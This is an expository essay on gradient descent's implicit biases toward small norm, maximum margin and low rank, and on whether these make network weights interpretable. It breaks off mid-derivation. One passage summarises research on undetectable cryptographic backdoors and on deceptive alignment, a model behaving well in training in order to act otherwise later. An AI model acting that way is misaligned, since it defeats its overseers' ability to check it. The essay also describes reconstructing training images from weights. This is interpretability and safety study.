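# Implicit parameter-space biases of gradient descent: minimum norm, low rank and sparsity, and what they imply for reading a network's weights

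## One function, many weight settings: the question and the argument

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list. It alternates between multiplying by matrices and applying a simple nonlinear operation, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Its adjustable constants, called parameters or weights, are mostly the entries of those matrices. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values.

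Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what such a procedure needs: an architecture f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights together; a dataset of inputs with the outputs wanted for them; a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on that dataset; and a learning rule. The basic learning rule is gradient descent. Starting from random weights, it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

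θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. Most training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ) = θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ)

Plain gradient descent with weight decay is gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, because the gradient of that penalty is λθ.

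### More weights than constraints

Each training example puts a condition on the weights. Take a model with two weights, f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single example, the input (1, 1) with output 2. Fitting it requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, which holds for a whole line of weight settings, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−98, 100). On the input (1, 0), these three perfect fits return 1, 2 and −98. In general, n consistent linear conditions on p weights leave at least p − n directions free. The count is less exact for nonlinear networks, but they too usually have more weights than training examples, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that many settings then fit the data exactly, even when the labels are random.

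Most of those fits are useless on new data, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out, and yet trained networks tend to do well there. Something must be choosing among the fits. An implicit bias is a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training method and that nobody wrote into the loss. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because every gradient points along the direction (1, 1) and the weights never leave that line. The definition in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) adds that the favoured properties help the network on new data. The bare term carries no such promise. (Weight decay, being a penalty, is strictly an explicit bias, but it works on the same choice.)

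Researchers began studying implicit bias mainly to explain why networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the usual explanation, which is that the learning algorithm has an implicit bias towards simple models, and simple models generalise well. This explanation covers which function the network learns but not which weights implement it, and anyone who wants to read the weights needs to know both.

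### The same function from different weights

Knowing which function a network computes does not determine its weights. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so f(x) = abx. Fitting a single training example, with input 1 and output 6, requires ab = 6. Every pair of weights with this product, such as 2 and 3 or 60 and 0.1, gives the same function, f(x) = 6x.

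No behavioural test can distinguish those two networks, but they differ considerably inside. On the input 1, the hidden neuron has the value 2 in the first network and 60 in the second, so an error of 0.01 in b changes the output by 0.02 in the first and by 0.6 in the second. A network's encoding is the particular setting of the weights with which it computes its function. Here the data determine the function completely but leave a curve of possible encodings.

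A preference for small weights would narrow the choice. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, and 2ab is 12 everywhere on the curve, the sum of squares has its minimum of 12 where a = b = √6 or a = b = −√6. The sum is 13 for the pair 2 and 3, and 3600.01 for the pair 60 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent started at 60 and 0.1 stays there, because the loss and its gradient are both zero. Weight decay moves the pair along the curve towards equal factors but leaves a slight misfit. With loss ½(ab − 6)² and a small penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), the pair settles where a = b and ab = 6 − λ.

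Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the matrix version for a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, which computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. If the matrices are the single numbers W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 3, Q = 30 turns them into 60 and 0.1. With larger matrices, Q can also rotate the hidden layer or mix its neurons, and the freedom is almost total. Braun and colleagues found solutions that perform a small task perfectly while their hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

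Different weights can also compute the same function in working networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the value and output matrices of an attention head, the part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another, affect the result only through their product W_O W_V. In networks with ReLUs, other changes to the weights also leave every output unchanged. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a layer.

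### Norm, rank and sparsity

The proposed preferences are for different kinds of smallness, which are easy to confuse. Three matrices with the same L2 norm show how they differ.

| Matrix, row by row | L2 norm | L1 norm | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (0, 3) | 5 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| (4, 3), (0, 0) | 5 | 7 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
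| (2.5, 2.5), (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Each matrix maps the circle of inputs of length 1 to an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The first matrix gives an ellipse with two non-zero half-axes. The other two flatten the circle to a line segment, so only one input direction affects the output, and inputs at right angles to it map to zero. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in the output. Because rank changes in jumps, theorists often use the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, as a continuous substitute.

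The third matrix is compatible with a bias towards low rank, even though it has no zeros. A bias towards zeros does not favour either of the first two matrices over the other.

Sparsity means having few non-zero elements, but these may be weights, neurons or activations, so each use of the term should specify which. Let each row of the matrix hold the incoming weights of one neuron, followed by a ReLU. The first two matrices are sparse in their weights, half of which are zero. The second is also sparse in neurons, because its second neuron never responds to any input and could be deleted. Neither neuron in the first matrix can be deleted, but the input (1, 0) activates only one of them and (0, 1) only the other. This is sparsity of activations, which depends on the inputs as much as on the weights.

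### Tangled, obfuscated, or merely complicated

Suppose a two-layer linear network copies two inputs to two outputs, with a separate hidden neuron for each, so that both its matrices are the identity. If we replace the first matrix with Q, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the second with Q's inverse, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the network still copies its inputs. But each hidden neuron now mixes the two inputs, and the output layer must subtract to recover them. This is a tangled encoding, in which separate parts of a computation share weights, or one part is spread over many weights, with no intent to hide anything. The tangling raises the sum of squared weights from 4 to 14. The argument below builds on the intuition that tangling increases this sum, though that is not quite reliable even here, because rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees mixes the inputs just as thoroughly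 and leaves the sum at 4.

Anyone can undo this tangle by multiplying the two matrices. In an obfuscated encoding, by contrast, no efficient procedure can extract more from the weights than it could by running the network on chosen inputs and observing the outputs. Cryptographers have several formal versions of this idea.

Tangling and obfuscation are properties of how the weights encode a function, and they can affect functions as simple as copying. They differ from complexity in the function itself, which no choice of weights can remove. For example, a directory of a million unrelated telephone numbers has no short description, so any network that stores it must be large. The network could still devote one neuron to each entry, and a patient reader could check them all. When a real network is hard to read, we usually don't know whether the cause is tangling, obfuscation or the complexity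 of the function.

### Why anyone wants to read the weights

People can test an AI system to judge what it will do, but only on the cases they think of. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that testing alone cannot assure safety. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares the goal of studying a model's internals to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how the model works. Simon and colleagues stress that developers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the difficulty is how complex these records are.

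For some networks the difficulty may be impossible to overcome. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reviews the theory of backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger and much as before on ordinary ones. One construction the paper describes uses a digital signature scheme. Anyone with the secret key can perturb any input so that the model behaves differently. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to tell the altered model from an ordinary one, even with access to the weights.

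That result is worst-case because an adversary picked the weights. ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later, and in that case the weights come from ordinary training. ARC considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. It finds obfuscation in an informal sense much more plausible, since most trained networks remain largely opaque to the people who study them. This second judgement is less well supported than the first, because the present failure to read a network may come from tangling, a complicated function or poor tools, none of which is obfuscation in the strict sense. ARC also points out a problem with treating training as an adversary, which is that an unconstrained adversary always wins and any constraint one imposes may be unrealistic.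 A proven bias of gradient descent would provide a constraint that comes from training itself.

### The argument in three steps

The hope that such a bias keeps networks readable can be set out as follows.

1. Training reaches weights of small norm, low rank or few active parts.
2. Weights of that kind fix the encoding: of all the settings that compute the function, only one, or a few that hardly differ, are small in the relevant sense.
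3. Encodings fixed in this way are readable.

If all three steps hold, networks trained in the ordinary way cannot contain tangled or obfuscated encodings. The argument works for the product ab = 6. Weight decay brings both factors close to √6 or both close to −√6, and two equal factors are easy to interpret. But each step can fail while the other two hold, and the sections below test them in that order.

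The closest published argument is from Bushnaq and colleagues, who use a different notion of simplicity. They start from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It predicts a bias towards degenerate solutions, which have many free directions in which the weights can move without affecting the loss. In the simplest case, a network with N weights and N_free such directions has an effective parameter count of N − N_free. They also give a heuristic argument that modular networks, whose parts interact little, are likely to be more degenerate. Together, these two claims suggest that training favours modular networks.

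This theory gives the three steps only limited support, for two reasons. First, most of its results concern Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that gradient descent need not find the weights that the theory rates most probable. Second, degeneracy is different from small norm. Every point on the curve ab = 6 has two weights and one free direction, so the effective parameter count is 1 everywhere on the curve and does not distinguish a = 2, b = 3 from a = 60, b = 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues treat degeneracy as an obstacle to reading a network, because weights that play no part in the computation obscure the ones that do. They propose changing to a representation without degeneracy.

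ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* makes a related argument. If the explanation of a model is smaller than the model, a random or exhaustive search that finds the model could find the explanation in no more time. For a search by small local changes, the same must hold at each step, and ARC thinks it very plausible that the argument extends to gradient descent. The post qualifies the premise that explanations are smaller. Even if the premise held, the argument would give a way to find an explanation alongside the training run, but it would not show that the finished weights are legible by themselves.

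Each step is open to doubt. On the first, *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) traces the conjecture that the optimiser implicitly minimises a norm back to 2014 work by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, and cites strong later evidence against it. Many of the theorems that establish an implicit bias also describe an idealised process, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* observes that most of them let the step size go to zero.

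Braun and colleagues partly support the second step. In their two-layer linear networks, minimising the sum of squared weights determines how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, so that layer can vary only by rotation or reflection. Good performance on new data does not constrain the hidden layer in this way. Researchers studied implicit bias to explain why networks generalise, but a network may generalise well and still have a hidden layer that reflects nothing of the task.

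The clearest evidence for the third step comes from networks trained to have sparse weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a language model in which most weights were forced to zero during training. The model was then pruned to the smallest circuit, or sub-network, that could still do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model of comparable loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the weights in such models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. These results are good evidence that sparse weights make a network easier to interpret, but they give no reason to think that gradient descent produces sparse weights without being forced to.

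## Minimum norm and maximum margin

The best-understood implicit biases concern the L2 norm. One optimisation problem covers most of them: find the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that do the task. The problem has one form for regression and another for classification.

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every training example i (regression)

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i (classification)

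Here ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights. In regression, the targets yᵢ are numbers the network must match exactly. In two-class classification, each label yᵢ is 1 or −1, the sign of the output is the predicted label, and the constraint is that the output has the correct sign by a margin. The loss does not include the norm, so the first step of the argument depends on when lowering the loss alone leads to a solution of these problems.

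### Regression ends at the nearest fit

For a linear model f(x; w) = w·x the proof is short. The squared loss ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² has the gradient Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step therefore adds some combination of the inputs to the weights, and any part of the starting weights w₀ at right angles to all the inputs stays as it was. Suppose training converges to an exact fit w, and let w′ be any other exact fit. The two agree on every training input, so w′ − w is at right angles to all of them, while w − w₀ is a combination of them. By Pythagoras,

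‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − w‖² + ‖w − w₀‖²

so w is the exact fit closest to the starting point. Started from zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit of smallest norm. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, give the closed form w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y for linearly independent inputs, where X has the inputs as its rows.

A linear model with weights (u, v) fits a single example with input (3, 4) and target 10 when 3u + 4v = 10. Starting from (0, 0) with step size 0.02, gradient descent moves first to (0.6, 0.8), where the output is 5, and then to (0.9, 1.2), where it is 7.5. The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (1.2, 1.6), which has norm 2. If training starts from (4, −3) instead, the initial output is also 0, because (4, −3) is at right angles to (3, 4). The updates are therefore the same, and the weights approach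 (5.2, −1.4), which has a norm of about 5.4. Both trained models output 10 on the training input, but on (1, 0) they output 1.2 and 5.2.

Weight decay removes the leftover. The loss gradient has no component along (4, −3), so only weight decay changes that part of the weights, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.998, and the leftover halves about every 346 steps. The part along the input settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general solution, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which here is about (1.195, 1.594) and produces an output of 9.96. A smaller λ brings the result closer to the minimum-norm fit, but the leftover takes longer to disappear.

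Stopping training early also acts like a penalty on squared weights, an effect that Rudoler and colleagues recover empirically. In the example, the weights after a single step from zero, (0.6, 0.8), are exactly the solution with λ = 25. However, early stopping leaves the component along (4, −3) unchanged. This matters in practice because networks start from random weights, not from zero, so a plain training run keeps whatever part of its starting point the data don't affect.

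### Squared factors and absolute products

In a linear model each function has only one setting of the weights, so the choice of encoding does not arise. It arises once weights multiply each other. Because (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative,

a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|

with equality exactly when |a| = |b|. The smallest a² + b² with ab = m is therefore 2|m|, which for m = 6 is the 12 found earlier. A weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) on two factors amounts, once they are balanced, to a penalty of λ|m| on their product. An L2 penalty on the factors thus acts as an L1 penalty on the product.

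This changes the function as well as the encoding. Replacing u and v in the regression example with the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ gives a small diagonal network, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. The least sum of squared weights for given u and v is then 2(|u| + |v|). This is 5.6 for the fit (1.2, 1.6) but 5 for (0, 2.5), so the minimum-norm solution does not use the first input coordinate. With k factors per coordinate, the least sum of squares for a product m is k|m|^(2/k), which favours a few large products even more strongly. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, credit that result to Gunasekar and colleagues, who also showed that a fully connected linear network does not have this bias and minimises the L2 norm of the combined weights. When the factors are matrices, the nuclear norm replaces |m|.

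Without weight decay, the balance between the factors depends on their initial values. Theorists often study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Then a changes at the rate −bg and b at the rate −ag, so a² and b² both change at the rate −2abg, and the difference a² − b² stays constant. Factors that start near zero therefore stay nearly balanced, and a large initial imbalance persists. Many theorems on implicit bias assume a small initialisation partly for this reason.

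### Classification settles only a direction

The usual classification losses have no minimum at which training could stop. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y f(x; w) is the signed output on an example. It is positive for every q and keeps falling as q grows, so once a linear classifier gets every example right, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further. The norm of the weights therefore grows without limit, but their direction w/‖w‖ can converge, and the direction alone determines which class the model picks.

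Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the direction goes. They assume that some linear classifier gets all the training examples right, that the loss has an exponential tail like the logistic loss, and that the step size is fixed and small enough. Then from any starting point

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ solves the classification problem at the head of this section and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The margin is the smallest q relative to the size of the weights, and ŵ points in the direction that makes it as large as possible.

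The exponential tail of the loss produces this result. When the loss is e^(−q), each example pulls on the weights in proportion to e^(−q). If one example has q = 5 and another has q = 10, the first pulls about 148 times as hard. Doubling the weights doubles both values of q, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the norm grows, only the examples with the smallest q still contribute. These are the support vectors, and the weights end up pointing along a non-negative combination of them.

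Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction here, but the weights approach that direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. If the earlier input (3, 4) now has label 1 and gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from (4, −3), the starting component never changes, and the weights at time t are (4, −3) plus log(1 + 25t)/25 times (3, 4). At t = 1,000,000 the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, yet the weights still point 56 degrees away from their limiting direction. They come within 10 degrees only when t is roughly 10⁶⁰. In any realistic run, the starting component therefore survives in classification too, unless weight decay removes it. Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that the minimiser of a penalised loss approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty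 shrinks to zero. With a fixed penalty, as Soudry and colleagues point out, the minimiser is in general only near that direction.

They saw similar behaviour outside the linear case when they trained a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the norm of the last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose despite the lower error because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, which increases the loss on them. The theorem does not cover this network, so the agreement is only suggestive.

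### The margin of a deep network

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by any c > 0 multiplies the output by cᵏ for some fixed k. A ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added to the neurons' inputs) and no connections that skip a layer. Its k is then the number of layers.

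The margin on example i is qᵢ(θ) = yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ), and the normalised margin is γ(θ) = (smallest qᵢ)/‖θ‖ᵏ, which does not change when all the weights are scaled by the same positive factor. Maximising γ is equivalent to minimising ‖θ‖ subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i, because rescaling any θ with a positive margin until its smallest qᵢ equals 1 gives it norm γ^(−1/k), which is smaller when γ is larger.

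Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this margin,

γ̃ = log(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖ᵏ

never decreases under gradient flow once the loss L is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their argument for the exponential loss takes only a few lines. Let r = ‖θ‖. Homogeneity gives ∇qᵢ·θ = kqᵢ, so the norm grows according to

½ d(r²)/dt = k Σ qᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ≥ k L log(1/L)

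where the inequality holds because every qᵢ is at least log(1/L). Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. That is at least the square of their outward speed alone:

−dL/dt ≥ (dr/dt)² = ½ d(r²)/dt · d(log r)/dt

Dividing by ½ d(r²)/dt and using the lower bound on it gives

d/dt log log(1/L) ≥ k · d/dt log r

which says exactly that log γ̃ does not decrease. The slack in the argument comes from sideways motion, so the smoothed margin strictly rises whenever the weights change direction. It differs from γ by at most log n/rᵏ for n examples, and this gap closes as the norm grows.

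The margin again grows slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size and reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than anyone trains a working model to reach. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, remarks that theorists understand the models gradient descent reaches very early or very late in training, but not those in between, where practice seems to lie.

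Lyu and Li described only the points that the direction of the weights might approach, but Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction does converge. Gronich and Vardi (2026) report in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that other researchers have analysed some networks that are not homogeneous. They also show that changing the optimiser changes the norm in which the margin grows. The finite-step version of Lyu and Li's theorem requires smooth networks, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

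### What the limit says about the encoding

What these theorems establish about the limit is weaker than optimality. They show that it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule that the gradient vanishes at a minimum to problems with constraints. After rescaling, there are numbers αᵢ, one per training example, such that

- θ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights (stationarity);
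- yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i;
- αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i;
- αᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) = 1.

The weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at only the hardest training examples, those exactly on the margin.

For a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), this restricts the encoding in ways one can write down. Suppose that no margin example gives any neuron an input of exactly zero. Stationarity then requires

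wⱼ = vⱼ Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

with the sum running over the margin examples that activate neuron j. The incoming weights of each neuron are a mixture of training inputs, with nothing left over from the initialisation. Multiplying both sides by wⱼ and comparing with the matching equation for vⱼ gives ‖wⱼ‖ = |vⱼ|. This is the balance from the identity for a² + b², so the limit excludes lopsided encodings like the pair 60 and 0.1. The equation also forces any two neurons that respond to the same non-empty set of margin examples to point in the same direction, because the sum is identical for both. A layer of a thousand neurons may therefore contain only a few distinct ones.

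This supports the second step of the argument, at least in the limit and for shallow networks. It does not support the third, because a mixture of several hundred training images describes a neuron precisely but not in a way that a person could interpret. The conditions also allow a neuron to split into several smaller copies without increasing the norm, and Soudry and colleagues had already noted that nonlinear networks have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions.

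### Recovering the training data

If the weights are a sum of gradients at training examples, it may be possible to solve for the examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They treated the weights as known and searched for images xᵢ and coefficients αᵢ that minimise the squared mismatch in the stationarity equation, with penalties on negative αᵢ and pixel values outside the allowed range.

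Their main networks had three layers, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. One learned to tell animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to tell odd from even digits in 500 MNIST images. To approach the theorem's conditions, they gave the first layer very small starting weights and trained on the full dataset for a million epochs. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation, and its 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values.

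The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but plainly recognisable. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of examples on the margin. The search also worked on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which is not homogeneous. For comparison, Haim and colleagues tried model inversion, which looks for inputs that push the output to an extreme, but on the image networks it produced only blurred class averages.

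Haim and colleagues also looked directly at the 1,000 weight vectors of the first layer, and no more than three or four resembled a training image. The small norm did not make the images stored in the weights visible, but it did provide the equation needed to recover them. The recovered images are training data, and knowing all 500 does not explain how the network tells an animal from a vehicle.

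*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) later extended the reconstruction method to several classes, weight decay and other losses. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such reconstructions still work only for datasets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple fully connected networks. That paper uses the KKT conditions for an easier task, picking out the training examples from a pool of candidates.

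Counting equations also overstates how much the weights determine. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many datasets can satisfy the equations the attack uses. In a two-layer network, the gradient varies linearly with the input as long as the same neurons stay active. Two examples on either side of a training example can therefore replace it if their coefficients add up to the original coefficient and their weighted average is the original input. When the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the substitutes can lie arbitrarily far from the original. Narrowing the search requires knowledge of the data, such as the range of pixel values. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the reconstructions moved away from the real images as this knowledge became weaker.

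Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, but Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes networks harder to attack by bringing them closer to the limit. Their settings differ, since Refael and colleagues leave prior knowledge out of the analysis. In both settings, the KKT conditions tie the weights closely to the data but do not uniquely determine the data from the weights.

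### A stationary point need not be the smallest

The more serious weakness is in the first step. The KKT conditions guarantee a global optimum for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network, because its constraints are not convex. Vardi and colleagues found that gradient flow can converge to a direction that is not even locally optimal, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights would satisfy the same constraints with a smaller norm.

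Their example has two hidden ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose neuron 1 starts out active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and neuron 2 starts out active on neither. Neuron 2 then receives no gradient, so its weights never change. Neuron 1 has to classify both examples, and since their first coordinates cancel, it ends up using only the second. After rescaling to a margin of 1, its incoming weights are (0, 2) and its outgoing weight is 2, so the sum of squares is 8. A network with one neuron for each example would reach the same margin with a sum of about 3.9.

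If we flatten the inputs to (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the sums become 200 and about 4, and flattening the inputs further increases the ratio without limit. Standard random initialisation produces this starting point with a probability that does not vanish, so the start is not contrived.

Weight decay removed the leftover in regression, but it does not help here. It shrinks the silent neuron towards zero along its own direction, so the neuron stays silent on both inputs. Lyu and Li cite a result by Wei and colleagues that the global minimum of the penalised loss approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, but gradient descent need not find that minimum.

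Even in a network this small, the solution with the lower norm can be harder to describe. The higher-norm solution computes 4 × ReLU(x₂), where x₂ is the second coordinate, while the lower-norm solution needs two neurons that each depend on both coordinates.

How much the theory guarantees depends on the architecture, as the cases that Vardi and colleagues work out show.

| Network | What the limiting direction is guaranteed to be |
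|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | A global optimum |
| Linear, diagonal, two layers | Possibly not even a local optimum; a global optimum if every hidden neuron keeps non-zero incoming weights |
| ReLU, fully connected, two layers | Possibly not even a local optimum; a local optimum if no training example gives a hidden neuron an input of exactly zero |
| Linear or ReLU, convolutional, two layers | Possibly not even a local optimum, with or without that condition |
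| Linear or ReLU, diagonal, three or more layers | Possibly not even a local optimum, with or without that condition |

All the guarantees of a global optimum are for linear networks.

### Regression with ReLUs

For regression, the corresponding question stayed open longer. Lai and colleagues place their result between two earlier ones. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that, for a single ReLU neuron and badly chosen data, gradient descent does not in general find the minimum-norm solution, but it travels at most twice as far from its start as that solution is. Boursier and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient flow does reach the minimum norm when the inputs are exactly at right angles to one another. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so they are a natural case in between.

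Lai and colleagues proved that gradient descent then comes close to the minimum-norm solution but does not reach it. For n examples, the distance is of order √(n/s), where s is the total variance of the input's coordinates. With d uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, this is √(n/d). The proof covers one or two neurons with trained incoming weights and fixed outgoing signs. It also requires d to be well above n², which means far more than 10,000 dimensions for 100 examples.

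The gap has the same kind of cause as the leftover (4, −3). Suppose a single neuron can output only zero or positive numbers, so the closest it can get to a negative target is zero. At the start, every example activates the neuron. The first step therefore pushes the weights away from the inputs with negative targets, usually further than the minimum-norm solution requires. Those inputs soon stop activating the neuron and contribute no more gradient, and nothing in plain gradient descent removes the excess. If every target is positive, there is no excess and the match is exact.

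"Close" can be misleading here, because the minimum-norm weights also shrink as the dimension d grows. Each input has a squared length near d, so weights that fit n targets of ordinary size have a norm of order √(n/d), the same order as the gap. With a fixed mix of positive and negative targets, the gap is small in absolute terms but remains a roughly constant fraction of the weights' norm.

The theorem also assumes that training starts from small weights that make every example active. Simulations by Lai and colleagues show that, under ordinary random initialisation, an example with a positive target can start inactive and stay inactive. A single neuron then converges to a local minimum that does not fit the data, so the minimum-norm problem no longer describes where training ends.

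## Low rank

If two numbers have a fixed product m, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2|m|. Similarly, if two matrices have a fixed product, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values. Weight decay on the factors therefore penalizes the singular values of their product, which favors low rank. Gradient descent can also lower the rank without any penalty, and in some problems the norm of the weights grows without limit as it does so.

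### From squared norms to singular values

Suppose a two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁ = M. The singular value decomposition of M is USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the non-zero singular values σᵢ, and U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1. We can factor M by splitting each singular value evenly between the layers, with W₂ = U√S and W₁ = √S Vᵀ. Each factor then has a squared norm of Σσᵢ, so the total is 2Σσᵢ.

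No factorisation has a smaller total. Because UᵀMV = S, the nuclear norm is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀW₂W₁V, and

Σσᵢ = tr(UᵀW₂ · W₁V) ≤ ‖UᵀW₂‖ ‖W₁V‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²)

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second holds because multiplying by Uᵀ or V can only drop components, and the third uses the inequality for a² + b² again. The least total is therefore exactly twice the nuclear norm. For the three matrices compared at the start, this minimum is 14, 10 and 10, so weight decay favors the two rank-one matrices.

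More layers bring the penalty closer to rank itself. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, quotes the formula that Dai, Karzand and Srebro derived for L layers:

least total squared norm = L Σ σᵢ^(2/L)

As L grows, σ^(2/L) tends to 1 for every non-zero σ, so the sum comes to count the non-zero singular values. Two matrices on which nuclear norm and rank disagree show the change:

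| Layers | Singular values 1 and 1 (rank 2) | Singular values 5 and 0 (rank 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 103.3 |

With five or more layers, the rank-one matrix requires a smaller sum of squared weights, despite its larger nuclear norm. For large L, the minimum sum is approximately L times the rank, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values. Among matrices of equal rank, a deep linear network is therefore biased toward those with a small product.

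### Why singular values grow one at a time

These formulas describe the smallest weights, which training need not find. Training from small initial weights favours low rank for a different reason, which is the speed at which singular values grow. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, analysed gradient flow on a product W = W_N⋯W₁ whose layers start out balanced:

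W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers

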